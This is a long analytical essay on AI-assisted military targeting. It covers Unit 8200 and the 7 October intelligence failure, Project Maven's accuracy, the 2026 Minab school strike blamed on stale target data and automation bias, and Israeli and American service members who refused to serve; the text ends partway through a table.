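Former commanders of the unit met privately to discuss what they saw as a "religious attitude toward AI" under Sariel. According to three people who spoke to the Washington Post, Sariel and other intelligence leaders removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI, cut the number of Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups not working on data mining. If so, the officers who stayed would have seen that arguing inside the programme was risky.

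One person said that by October 2023, 60 percent of Unit 8200 worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Sariel had commanded the unit for less than three years of that decade, so the figure does not show how much of the change he caused. The unit had already been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when he arrived.

An internal inquiry by Dani Harari, an officer with a reputation for integrity, also found that the trouble began under Sariel's predecessors. The Jerusalem Post, which calls Sariel "Y", reports that Harari cleared him of giving important jobs to unqualified people out of loyalty. That does not settle the separate charge that Sariel pushed out his critics. The inquiry was also not independent, because Sariel had appointed Harari just after the attack.

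### Did the focus on AI help Hamas surprise Israel?

Two former senior commanders told the Washington Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Israel was unprepared on 7 October 2023. They said Unit 8200 once had a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could bypass their bosses and brief top commanders. The emphasis on technology eroded that culture, and an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's invasion plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

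That analyst is probably V., a non-commissioned officer. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes her warnings. In July 2023 she reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A lieutenant colonel replied that the plan sounded imaginary to him.

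The army's own investigation gives more detail about that officer, who worked in intelligence for the Gaza Division. According to the Jerusalem Post, he either never passed V.'s September warning to the head of military intelligence or did so only vaguely, on 3 October. Neither that nor V.'s own situation had much to do with software. She was of low rank, had done the research on her own initiative and belonged to a unit that collects intelligence, which a separate division interprets. She had also been warning since 2022 of an invasion that had not come.

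Direct access to senior leaders might have got V. past the lieutenant colonel, but those leaders already knew about the plan. Hanauer and Connell note that staff briefed the heads of military intelligence and the Southern Command on it in May 2022. In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior leaders that such an invasion was the gravest threat they faced. The leaders thought Hamas was incapable of it. V. could have given them the new information that Hamas was rehearsing the plan, so a meeting might still have changed some minds.

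Warnings from outside Unit 8200 failed too. Sentries watching the border fence reported near-daily drills by Hamas fighters. A human source in Gaza told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Egypt's intelligence chief reportedly telephoned the prime minister. These warnings fared no better than V.'s, which suggests that AI was not the main obstacle.

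Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza and refusing to question their belief that Hamas did not want a war. In 2021, for instance, intelligence officials reduced Unit 8200's coverage of Gaza and stopped collecting at night and at weekends. According to Israel National News, an expert committee later listed six main causes, which included "flawed organizational and operational culture" but not AI. The committee also said the army had not lacked intelligence.

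There is better evidence that enthusiasm for technology made existing problems worse. The army's investigators found that many intelligence officers had excellent technical training but too few understood how Hamas thought. The shared database known as "the pool" may also have weakened Unit 8200's sense that it had to warn anyone. The unit had previously selected important intelligence and sent it to commanders, but with the pool, users searched for what they wanted. Sariel's book advises analysts who find no answer to assume that they asked the wrong question. That advice is sensible for searching a database, but V.'s work answered a question that few commanders were asking.

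AI may also have made commanders too confident. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army's chief of staff and the prime minister believed Hamas had learned from the 2021 conflict how badly an AI-based war could hurt it. Hamas drew nearly the opposite lesson. The army also thought it had destroyed 100 km of tunnels, but later learned it had destroyed 25 km of a 500 km network. It is unclear from the report whether software produced the original estimate.

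Sariel resigned in September 2024. Fabian's *I did not fulfill my mission* quotes his letter, in which he said the unit had distributed detailed reports on Hamas's plans but had failed to overturn assumptions "either within the unit or among our partners". Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident* reports that he later told 600 commanders he had failed and asked for forgiveness, but also called the attack "a disease that spread through the military". A former commander of the unit disagreed that delivering the intelligence was enough. He thought the head of 8200 must also make sure that commanders understand it and act on it.

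Everyone in this dispute has a reputation to protect. Former commanders have a reason to blame Sariel, who changed their unit, and he has a reason to blame the wider army. On the evidence so far, the focus on AI was probably a contributing cause of the surprise but not the main one. Israel's intelligence services made a very similar mistake in 1973, when they had no AI.

### Cukor, Whitworth and Project Maven

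In the United States, the argument began with Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer frustrated by bad tools. He ran Project Maven from 2017 until late 2021, according to Lawfare, and is the central figure in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). In The Verge's interview *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson says he had seen American units in Afghanistan keep intelligence in spreadsheets and slides, then lose much of it when they rotated home. He wanted a map covered in white dots, each showing what was at that spot and what the military knew about it.

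Cukor clashed with Frank Whitworth, then the senior military intelligence officer for targeting. Cukor's job was to get new tools to the front quickly, while an officer in Whitworth's post has to care whether staff have checked each target properly.

Sceptics had plenty of evidence in the early years. Manson says that the first algorithms were not very good at identifying anything, and that many users did not believe in the AI and found its displays distracting. When American troops used Maven to find Russian tanks for Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed almost at once because they had been trained on images of deserts and could not recognise tanks in snow.

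Cukor's side could answer that the existing system was also failing. Analysts sometimes looked at as little as 4 percent of the drone video the military collected. The snow problem also proved fixable. After staff sent new satellite images of Russian equipment back to the United States and engineers retrained the algorithms, the algorithms became much better at spotting tanks. On one day in 2022, the Americans passed 267 "points of interest" to Ukraine. They avoided the word "target" because it would have implied that the United States had completed the checks and was taking a direct part in the war.

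Whitworth's agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, later took over much of Maven and did not slow it down. By 2026, Manson says, the agency was producing some intelligence reports entirely by AI, with no human involvement. This does not prove that the early doubts were mistaken. The software had improved, but the agency also had a stake in its success once it was running the programme. In Unit 8200, by contrast, several sceptics reportedly lost their posts because of the argument.

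The argument about speed has continued. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six steps: assessing the approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, communicating the decision, firing and reporting the result. With Maven, it needs them for two, deciding and firing, although people can supervise some of the rest. An official told Manson that the technology had raised the number of targets the military could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise it to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, somebody would have to approve a target about every 17 seconds, day and night. Many commanders would share the work, but the staff who prepare their decisions would have to keep pace.

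Supporters reply that Maven makes mistakes easier to find because it labels its data better than older systems did and lets headquarters follow what units in the field are doing. Manson often thinks about the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. According to the public American explanation, the embassy had recently moved, and one map showed the change but others did not. Someone had doubts and telephoned, but could not reach anyone in time. A connected system might have passed on those doubts in seconds, but it might also have sent the wrong address to a bomber before anyone could question it.

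### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

These figures don't account for how much video the analysts and the software can each process. Suppose a day's video contains 1,000 objects. Analysts who can watch only 4 percent of it will see about 40 objects and identify about 34 correctly. Software that processes all of it at 60 percent accuracy will identify 600 correctly, but if it mislabels the rest rather than missing them, it will also make 400 mistakes, compared with the analysts' six or so. Cukor bases his case on the 600 correct identifications, while the sceptics point to the 400 mistakes. Which matters more depends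 on whether someone checks each result before it becomes a target, and checking takes the time Maven is supposed to save.

Software can also overstate its reliability. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting system, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. A low confidence score would at least have prompted analysts to check the results again. The general blamed the training data.

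The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison. Maven's current models may well be much better, since AI has improved greatly since 2024, so the 60 percent figure is not a reliable guide to the system used against Iran. The programme's secrecy makes this hard to settle. Its budget is classified, and Lawfare notes that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets on the front in Ukraine, because the rest are camouflaged. He considered it effective against uncamouflaged targets in large offensives, and the article notes that this may apply to Iran's fixed military bases.

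### American commanders who urged caution in 2026

Several serving and retired officers commented on AI targeting during and after the Iran campaign. They were worried about different things, and some strongly support the technology, though news reports tended to group them as cautious voices.

Some officers in Manson's reporting worried about the speed of targeting and warned that a person's last-minute assessment can save lives. Others thought the acceleration was inevitable. Jim Mattis, a retired general and former defence secretary, objected for a different reason, which would apply even if every strike were accurate: he thought that targeting is no substitute for strategy and that hitting many targets does not win a war.

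Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, was concerned about reliability. He told a conference in Florida that troops must be "very careful" about how they use AI in delivering lethal force, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. Bradley could imagine AI determining what to hit, provided that people were confident it would direct violence only where they intended. A sufficiently reliable system could presumably meet that condition.

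Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, compared autonomous systems to landmines, which cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to recall, in the Task & Purpose article *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He called for good data, robust validation and human oversight. Korsak had earlier pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria.

Two of Bradley's colleagues emphasised office work instead. The command's top enlisted member saw AI taking over administrative tasks, and its head of acquisition wanted it to reduce mundane work and enhance operators' judgement without replacing it. A Pentagon official, asked by reporters about Bradley's remarks, said the aim was to help troops find and strike targets faster. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that both descriptions of military AI were true, and that the public often underestimates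 how cautious the military is with new technology, since commanders also want to avoid killing civilians or their own troops.

Other retired officers argued on principle for limits on AI's role. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, said that a commander would ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Neither objected to Maven as the Pentagon describes it. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, favoured using AI to help select targets, because a shortage of analysts in his day had left a lot of intelligence unused.

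Deptula's distinction depends on whether commanders and operators retain "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". At the 18th Airborne Corps, a person still decides whether to strike, but software now does much of the assessment behind that decision. Two officers could therefore accept Deptula's test but disagree about whether the corps passes it.

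## Why did an analyst's warning not stop the strike on the Minab school?

The war that prompted those officers' comments began on 28 February 2026. On its first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American military was attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. About seven years earlier, an American analyst had written a note saying that the building was now a school, but the people who prepared the target apparently never saw the note.

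The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the American side therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### The strike and the death toll

Teachers heard at about 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who collected his ten-year-old son, left for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

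Witnesses are probably right that the strike came later than around 10:45, the time the provincial governor gave. A teacher who was standing in the yard remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later. A father said he reached the school at around 11:20, just before the attack. Iran's education ministry counted three hits on the school.

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. Eight munitions experts who watched a video from the scene told The Washington Post that it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, hitting a building near the school (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*).

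Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen cites a much higher count from Iranian state media.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
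| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 156 | 120 |

The Airwars count is the most reliable, because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name. The prosecutor's total, which includes a six-month fetus, is nearly the same. He announced it in April as a correction to the earlier total of 168, so the Iranian authorities do not seem to have inflated it. The claim that 168 *children* died is probably a garbled version of that earlier total. American politicians still tend to use 175, as about two dozen Democratic senators did in a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

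The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

### A school on the site of an old base

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to the New York Times, a fence went up between the school and the base. Nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. The Post found a play area on Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

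The school's ties to the Guard did not make it a lawful target. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and the school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Guard and other state institutions.

American records still listed the school as a military building. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the school's entry probably lay with either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. If the two offices were also unsure, each could easily have assumed that the other was checking. The DIA had also long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

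The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

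### The analyst's note

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the entry there stayed the same. According to the Decoder's summary, people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school, but word did not spread far enough between staffs and agencies to reach the people developing targets.

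A lack of recent pictures may only partly explain the strike, although officials mostly blamed "outdated" data. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence was up and the playground was visible from space. If the date is right, someone either failed to recognise the school in the picture or relied on the old label without looking closely.

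Nobody has reported that a superior rejected the analyst's finding. In another letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the analyst had "raised concerns" about the DIA's assessment, which makes the note sound more like an objection than the other accounts do. The note was probably a routine observation, and the analyst may not have known that the building was on a target list.

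V., the Israeli analyst, had a different problem, because an officer read her warning and dismissed it. A more open-minded superior or a right to take her case to someone senior might have helped her. Neither would have helped the American analyst, who as far as anyone knows had no dispute with anyone. A connection between the two systems might have saved the school, or a rule that anyone who spots such a change must make sure the target entry is corrected.

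### The warnings commanders did see

Commanders did receive a more general warning. In July 2026, three sources told CNN that senior officers had seen messages saying that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", Common Dreams reports. The alerts were built into the software that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said that commanders, rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed the alerts for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

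These alerts warned commanders that the information was old but, as far as the reports show, not that the building in Minab was a school. When many entries carry the same alert, people can easily start to ignore it, and it does not show which entry is the dangerous one.

Commanders could still have avoided the mistake without the analyst's note. If they had heeded the alerts and ordered a fresh look at each site, someone would probably have seen the painted walls and the sports field. CNN's reporting is therefore much more damaging to them than the story of the lost note, which alone might suggest they had no way of knowing.

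The published accounts describe only warnings on a system that people chose to bypass. It is unclear whether any officer argued for heeding those warnings. If one did and a commander refused, that would be overruled dissent.

### From the target list to the strike

The base in Minab was a deliberate target, the military's term for one that staff choose in advance. The United States had been preparing target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on one. Staff also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. Nobody has said publicly whether the school was on an older list or was one of these late additions.

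People who knew about the strike gave different accounts of the intended target. One told the Post that the building was an approved target and staff had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had gone astray or analysts had mistaken the school for the depot. The preliminary inquiry favoured a data error as the explanation. It found that the DIA had passed the building to Central Command with a code marking it as military, and that officers there had used this information to create the coordinates.

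Several people should have had a chance to catch the error. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking the DIA's data, and they are expected to compare old data with newer satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Military lawyers review the target list. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. A reviewer who saw only the old information would have had little reason to ask for one.

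Vetting by intelligence agencies is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the agencies to vet them. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted recently.

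A three-star commander usually approves such targets. The Pentagon has not said who approved this one.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

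### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and had hit 5,500 by 11 March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, compared with Israel's 430 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza. The first day's total was about three times the American daily average.

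The rush to prepare the strikes was probably more of a problem than the pace of the strikes. The school was on the target list before the war began, so nobody had to identify it in 86 seconds. According to Bloomberg, the order for such a large assault came only in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. They used the Maven Smart System to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes.

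A basic check of the first day's target list seems to have been feasible. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a target's entry with a recent satellite image and search for the address online, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Many were busy with other work, and some targets would have needed far longer, so checking might have delayed part of the list by a few days at most.

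The building had stood in the same place for well over a decade, so the strike could have waited while the target was checked again. Commanders could reply that a few days matter at the start of a war, and two people told the Post that the pace of the campaign had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. That is a good argument for hitting missile launchers quickly, but a weaker one for hitting this building.

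The pace also slowed later because the military was running out of targets. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the military had mostly exhausted its list, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", a criticism similar to Mattis's.

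### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

The Pentagon once had staff whose main job was to look for such mistakes. In late 2022, at Congress's direction, it created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the regional commands had smaller teams. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut these staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department. These figures come from Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a newsletter that openly opposes the administration. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

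Wes Bryant joined the center in 2024 and ran its assessments of civilian harm. He told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He said that while he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the list was out of date. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

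The cuts ended an effort to fix the list and made a last-minute check much harder. At half an hour per target, ten people could have gone through the first day's list in about a week of ordinary office hours, while one person would have needed about three months. But if the list was already out of date while Bryant worked there, as his account suggests, the cuts did not create the problem. The center also existed for more than two years without anyone correcting the entry for the school.

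A full team might still have missed the school, since its members would have started from the same faulty entry. But they would have been asking whether civilians were there, while most of the other people who handled the target were preparing it for a strike.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thought AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copied what the military already did. Militaries rarely ask for features that help protect civilians, he said, so they do not get them.

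### How much did AI contribute?

In March 2026, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a common human error. Investigators had considered whether an AI model was to blame, including Anthropic's Claude, a language model that worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argued that AI would have been less likely to make this error because a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

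Earlier American strikes support those who blame human failures rather than AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists two in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer match, because military planners assumed that the CIA, which supplied the target, had verified it. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

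Bloomberg's September account gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry listed flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is overstated, because his own summary lists AI as one of several failures.

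The March and September accounts can both be true. The military label dated from when the building was part of the base, before Project Maven began in 2017, so the software cannot have introduced the mistake. People could still have relied on it too much when deciding what to check. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff mainly assumed the data was sound since the software had raised no alarm, rather than accepting a bad recommendation.

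CNN's sources describe repeated alerts about old data, but Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for an alert that never came. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from Maven, or only senior officers may have seen them. Or they may have covered the target list as a whole, when the staff were expecting a warning about a particular building. The full inquiry could presumably resolve the discrepancy.

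Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company is probably right on the first point, since the government keeps the database. But if Maven was never meant to catch stale data and some users believed it would, somebody had failed to explain the product to them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

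It is also unclear whether Maven played any part in selecting the school. The Post reports that the system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during the planning. The New York Times reports that the coordinates for this strike came from officers at Central Command, who may have been using Maven at the time. The former defence official who thought the site was already on a list warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

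AI may have contributed to the disaster mostly by increasing the number of targets, which it could do without making any error. CSIS credits Maven with helping to achieve a tenfold increase. With fewer targets, planners might have left out a low-priority building in Minab or had time to examine it. This is speculative, because Trump had made Iran's navy a priority and the base might have been on even a short list.

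Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that the remedy is more automation, such as a program that compares every target with Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. That seems sensible and inexpensive, but the program would have to be connected to the target database, and someone would have to act on the results. Detection alone did not prevent the strike at Minab, where a person had already noticed the change in 2019.

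### An inquiry that stayed closed

According to Cohen's sources, analysts finished the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment within a week of the strike, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the available intelligence.

One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The White House and Hegseth were furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying that a separate investigation by someone outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage.

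In March, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said this investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The general in charge submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The official who spoke to Cohen said the later delay was due to the complexity of the case, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's October reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month.

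Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews. Cohen's sources thought the material could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran avoid a similar mistake.

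## Who has refused to serve or reported a strike, and does the law protect them?

Groups of Israeli intelligence reservists have publicly refused to serve at least twice, in 2014 and 2025. After the Minab strike, an unusually large number of American service members asked how to leave the military. Hardly any of these people are known to have named AI as a reason. They objected to an occupation, a war or the killing of civilians, and most would presumably have objected to the same strikes if people had picked every target without AI.

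An analyst who objects only to how quickly staff check targets is in a different legal position, and mostly a worse one.

### The 43 reservists of 2014

On 12 September 2014, newspapers published a letter from 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, who said they would no longer take part in "actions against Palestinians". They addressed it to the prime minister, the chief of staff, the unit's commander and the head of military intelligence, Aviv Kohavi, who later boasted of how many targets the Gospel could produce. The text, published by the Institute for Palestine Studies as *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), is mainly about surveillance and does not mention AI. The signers wrote that the unit spied on Palestinians whether or not they were involved in violence, and that the military used what it learned to recruit collaborators.

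The signers did not object to the unit's work on other countries, and one of them told Ynet in *Intel troops* that they would return to full duty if the purpose were self-defence.

They also talked about air strikes. N., an Arabic translator, had watched on a screen as the air force killed someone in a Gaza orchard. Her team had taken the person for a wanted man, but when the smoke settled, a mother ran towards the body and they saw that it was a child. N. said that pilots felt blameless because they followed orders, and intelligence staff felt blameless because they only passed on information. Software adds another step between the intelligence and the strike, but in 2014 there were already enough steps for everyone involved to feel blameless.

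During the Gaza war of 2008, N. had complained to her officer that a strike on a police parade, which killed 89 policemen, was immoral. The officer agreed to pass her complaint up the chain of command, but she never got an answer.

Signers who had taught the unit's courses said they told trainees that there was no such thing as a manifestly unlawful order in Unit 8200. The lesson was based on a second lieutenant's refusal in 2003. After a bombing in Tel Aviv killed 23 people, the air force planned to strike a building in Gaza that belonged to Fatah, a Palestinian party. According to intelligence sources, the lieutenant was told to find out when people were inside, no matter who they were. He withheld the information, and the air force called off the strike. The military tried him, removed him from his post and gave him administrative work.

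Trainees heard nearly the opposite story, in which he was supposed to make sure the building was empty, and his refusal looks foolish. In the other version, he had a strong legal case and the military punished him anyway. He could stop the strike because it depended on information he was supposed to provide. An analyst has much less power to do this if a colleague or a program can supply the same information.

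The military said it had no record of the violations the 43 described, according to DW's *Israeli elite unit soldiers condemn army abuses* (2014). Its spokesman promised "serious disciplinary action", the Jewish news agency JTA reported in *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014). JTA's *IDF dismisses reservist signers of refusal letter* (2015) reports that the military dismissed all 43 from the reserves in January 2015 and accused them of trying to avoid mandatory service in order to make a political statement.

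The letter probably had little effect on Israeli opinion. *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter*, a Brookings commentary, pointed out that Israelis give more weight to refusals by pilots and ground troops, who take part in combat. Many see service in Unit 8200 as a comfortable job that leads to a better one. But Bruce Riedel, who contributed to the commentary, thought this was the first time members of the signals-intelligence service had spoken out in this way.

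### The letters of April 2025

On 10 April 2025 about 950 reservists and former members of the air force published a letter in several Israeli newspapers. They demanded the return of the hostages held in Gaza, even if that required an immediate end to the fighting, and said the war mainly served political and personal interests. Dan Halutz, a former chief of staff, signed the letter. N. had criticised him in 2014 for telling pilots they could sleep well after a strike that killed 14 civilians.

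Signing the letter against continuing the war was not a refusal to serve. Zitun and Ganot, in *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*, report that the military agreed, because nobody had disobeyed an order or ignored a call-up. It still barred the active reservists who had signed from serving. They made up about 10 percent of the signers, or roughly 95 people. Several dozen others had already withdrawn their names after talking to their commanders. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the military was set to expel "hundreds", which seems too high. The military gave no number when it announced the decision, according to the Associated Press (2025).

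The next day, more than 250 reservists and retirees from Unit 8200 published a letter supporting the air crews. Michaelis and Liebermann, in *Dissent against war grows in Israel's military*, quote its claim that continuing the war would lead to the deaths of hostages, soldiers and "innocents". The signers worried about the growing number of reservists who did not report for duty, which suggests they were not encouraging others to stay away. Levaton, in *250 reservists from IDF's 8200 intel unit back pilots*, also describes the letter as a demand for a change in the conduct of the war. None of the passages quoted in these reports mentions AI, although the press had been writing about Lavender for a year by then.

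Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the signers of the letters "a small group of bad apples" and said, without giving evidence, that foreign money was behind them. The military made the more serious argument that reservists could not use their position to oppose a war while taking part in it, or walk out of a control room and declare that they distrusted their commanders. It would presumably have given the same answer to a reservist who publicly criticised the use of Lavender, whatever that reservist thought of the war.

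Army sources quoted in The Jewish Independent's *Thousands of Israeli soldiers call for end to war in Gaza* said the dismissals had encouraged more reservists to sign similar letters.

### The refusal of June 2025

Two months later, 41 officers and reservists from intelligence and cyber units, including Unit 8200, went further and wrote a letter giving "notice of refusal to serve" in what they called "Netanyahu's survival war", according to Ynet's *Intelligence and cyber officers and soldiers in letter*. Some planned to refuse publicly and others more quietly. The letter identified them only as members of their units, so outsiders cannot tell how many worked on targeting.

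The signers accused the government of abandoning the hostages and prolonging the war to stay in power. They also wrote that when a government acts for ulterior motives, harms civilians and kills innocent people, its orders are "clearly illegal, and we must not obey them". Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war 'illegal'* (2025) quotes this passage. Daily Sabah's *41 Israeli soldiers refuse service, call Gaza 'Netanyahu's survival war'* reports that they condemned the war as a genocide, but neither "genocide" nor "AI" appears in the passages the other two outlets quote.

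Intelligence staff who work on targeting may well have signed because of what they saw in that work. But the letter rejects the war as a whole, so making Lavender slower or more accurate would not have resolved its objection.

Refusing an actual call-up can lead to prison. In 2025 the military sentenced Ron Feiner, another reservist, to 25 days, as Yahoo reported.

### American inquiries after Minab

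In the United States, most of the evidence comes from two groups that advise service members on how to leave the military. The Center on Conscience and War helps people apply for release as conscientious objectors. Quaker House answers calls to the GI Rights Hotline, which the center also supports.

The most widely repeated figure is a 1,000 percent increase. Mike Prysner, the center's director, gave it in Democracy Now!'s *From Gaza to Iran, Rise of Conscientious Objectors* as the increase in clients since the war began, but Dawn's *Conscientious objections to war rise sharply in US* gives it as the increase in calls to the hotline. Other figures from the two groups fit the claim about clients much better.

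The center sees about 50 applications in a typical year, or about four a month (New England News Collaborative, 2026). In March alone it took on more than 80 new clients (Lonsdorf and Bowman, 2026, *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse*). That is about 19 times the usual rate, so the 1,000 percent figure is, if anything, too low for clients. Calls to the center rose much less, from a handful a week to three or four a day, perhaps a fivefold increase. Quaker House's calls roughly doubled.

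Two later reports add information: Mann-Shafir (2026), *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*, and Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026), which relays reporting by MS NOW. An article The War Horse published before the war gives the number of calls the hotline normally receives.

| What the group counted | Before the war | After it began | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
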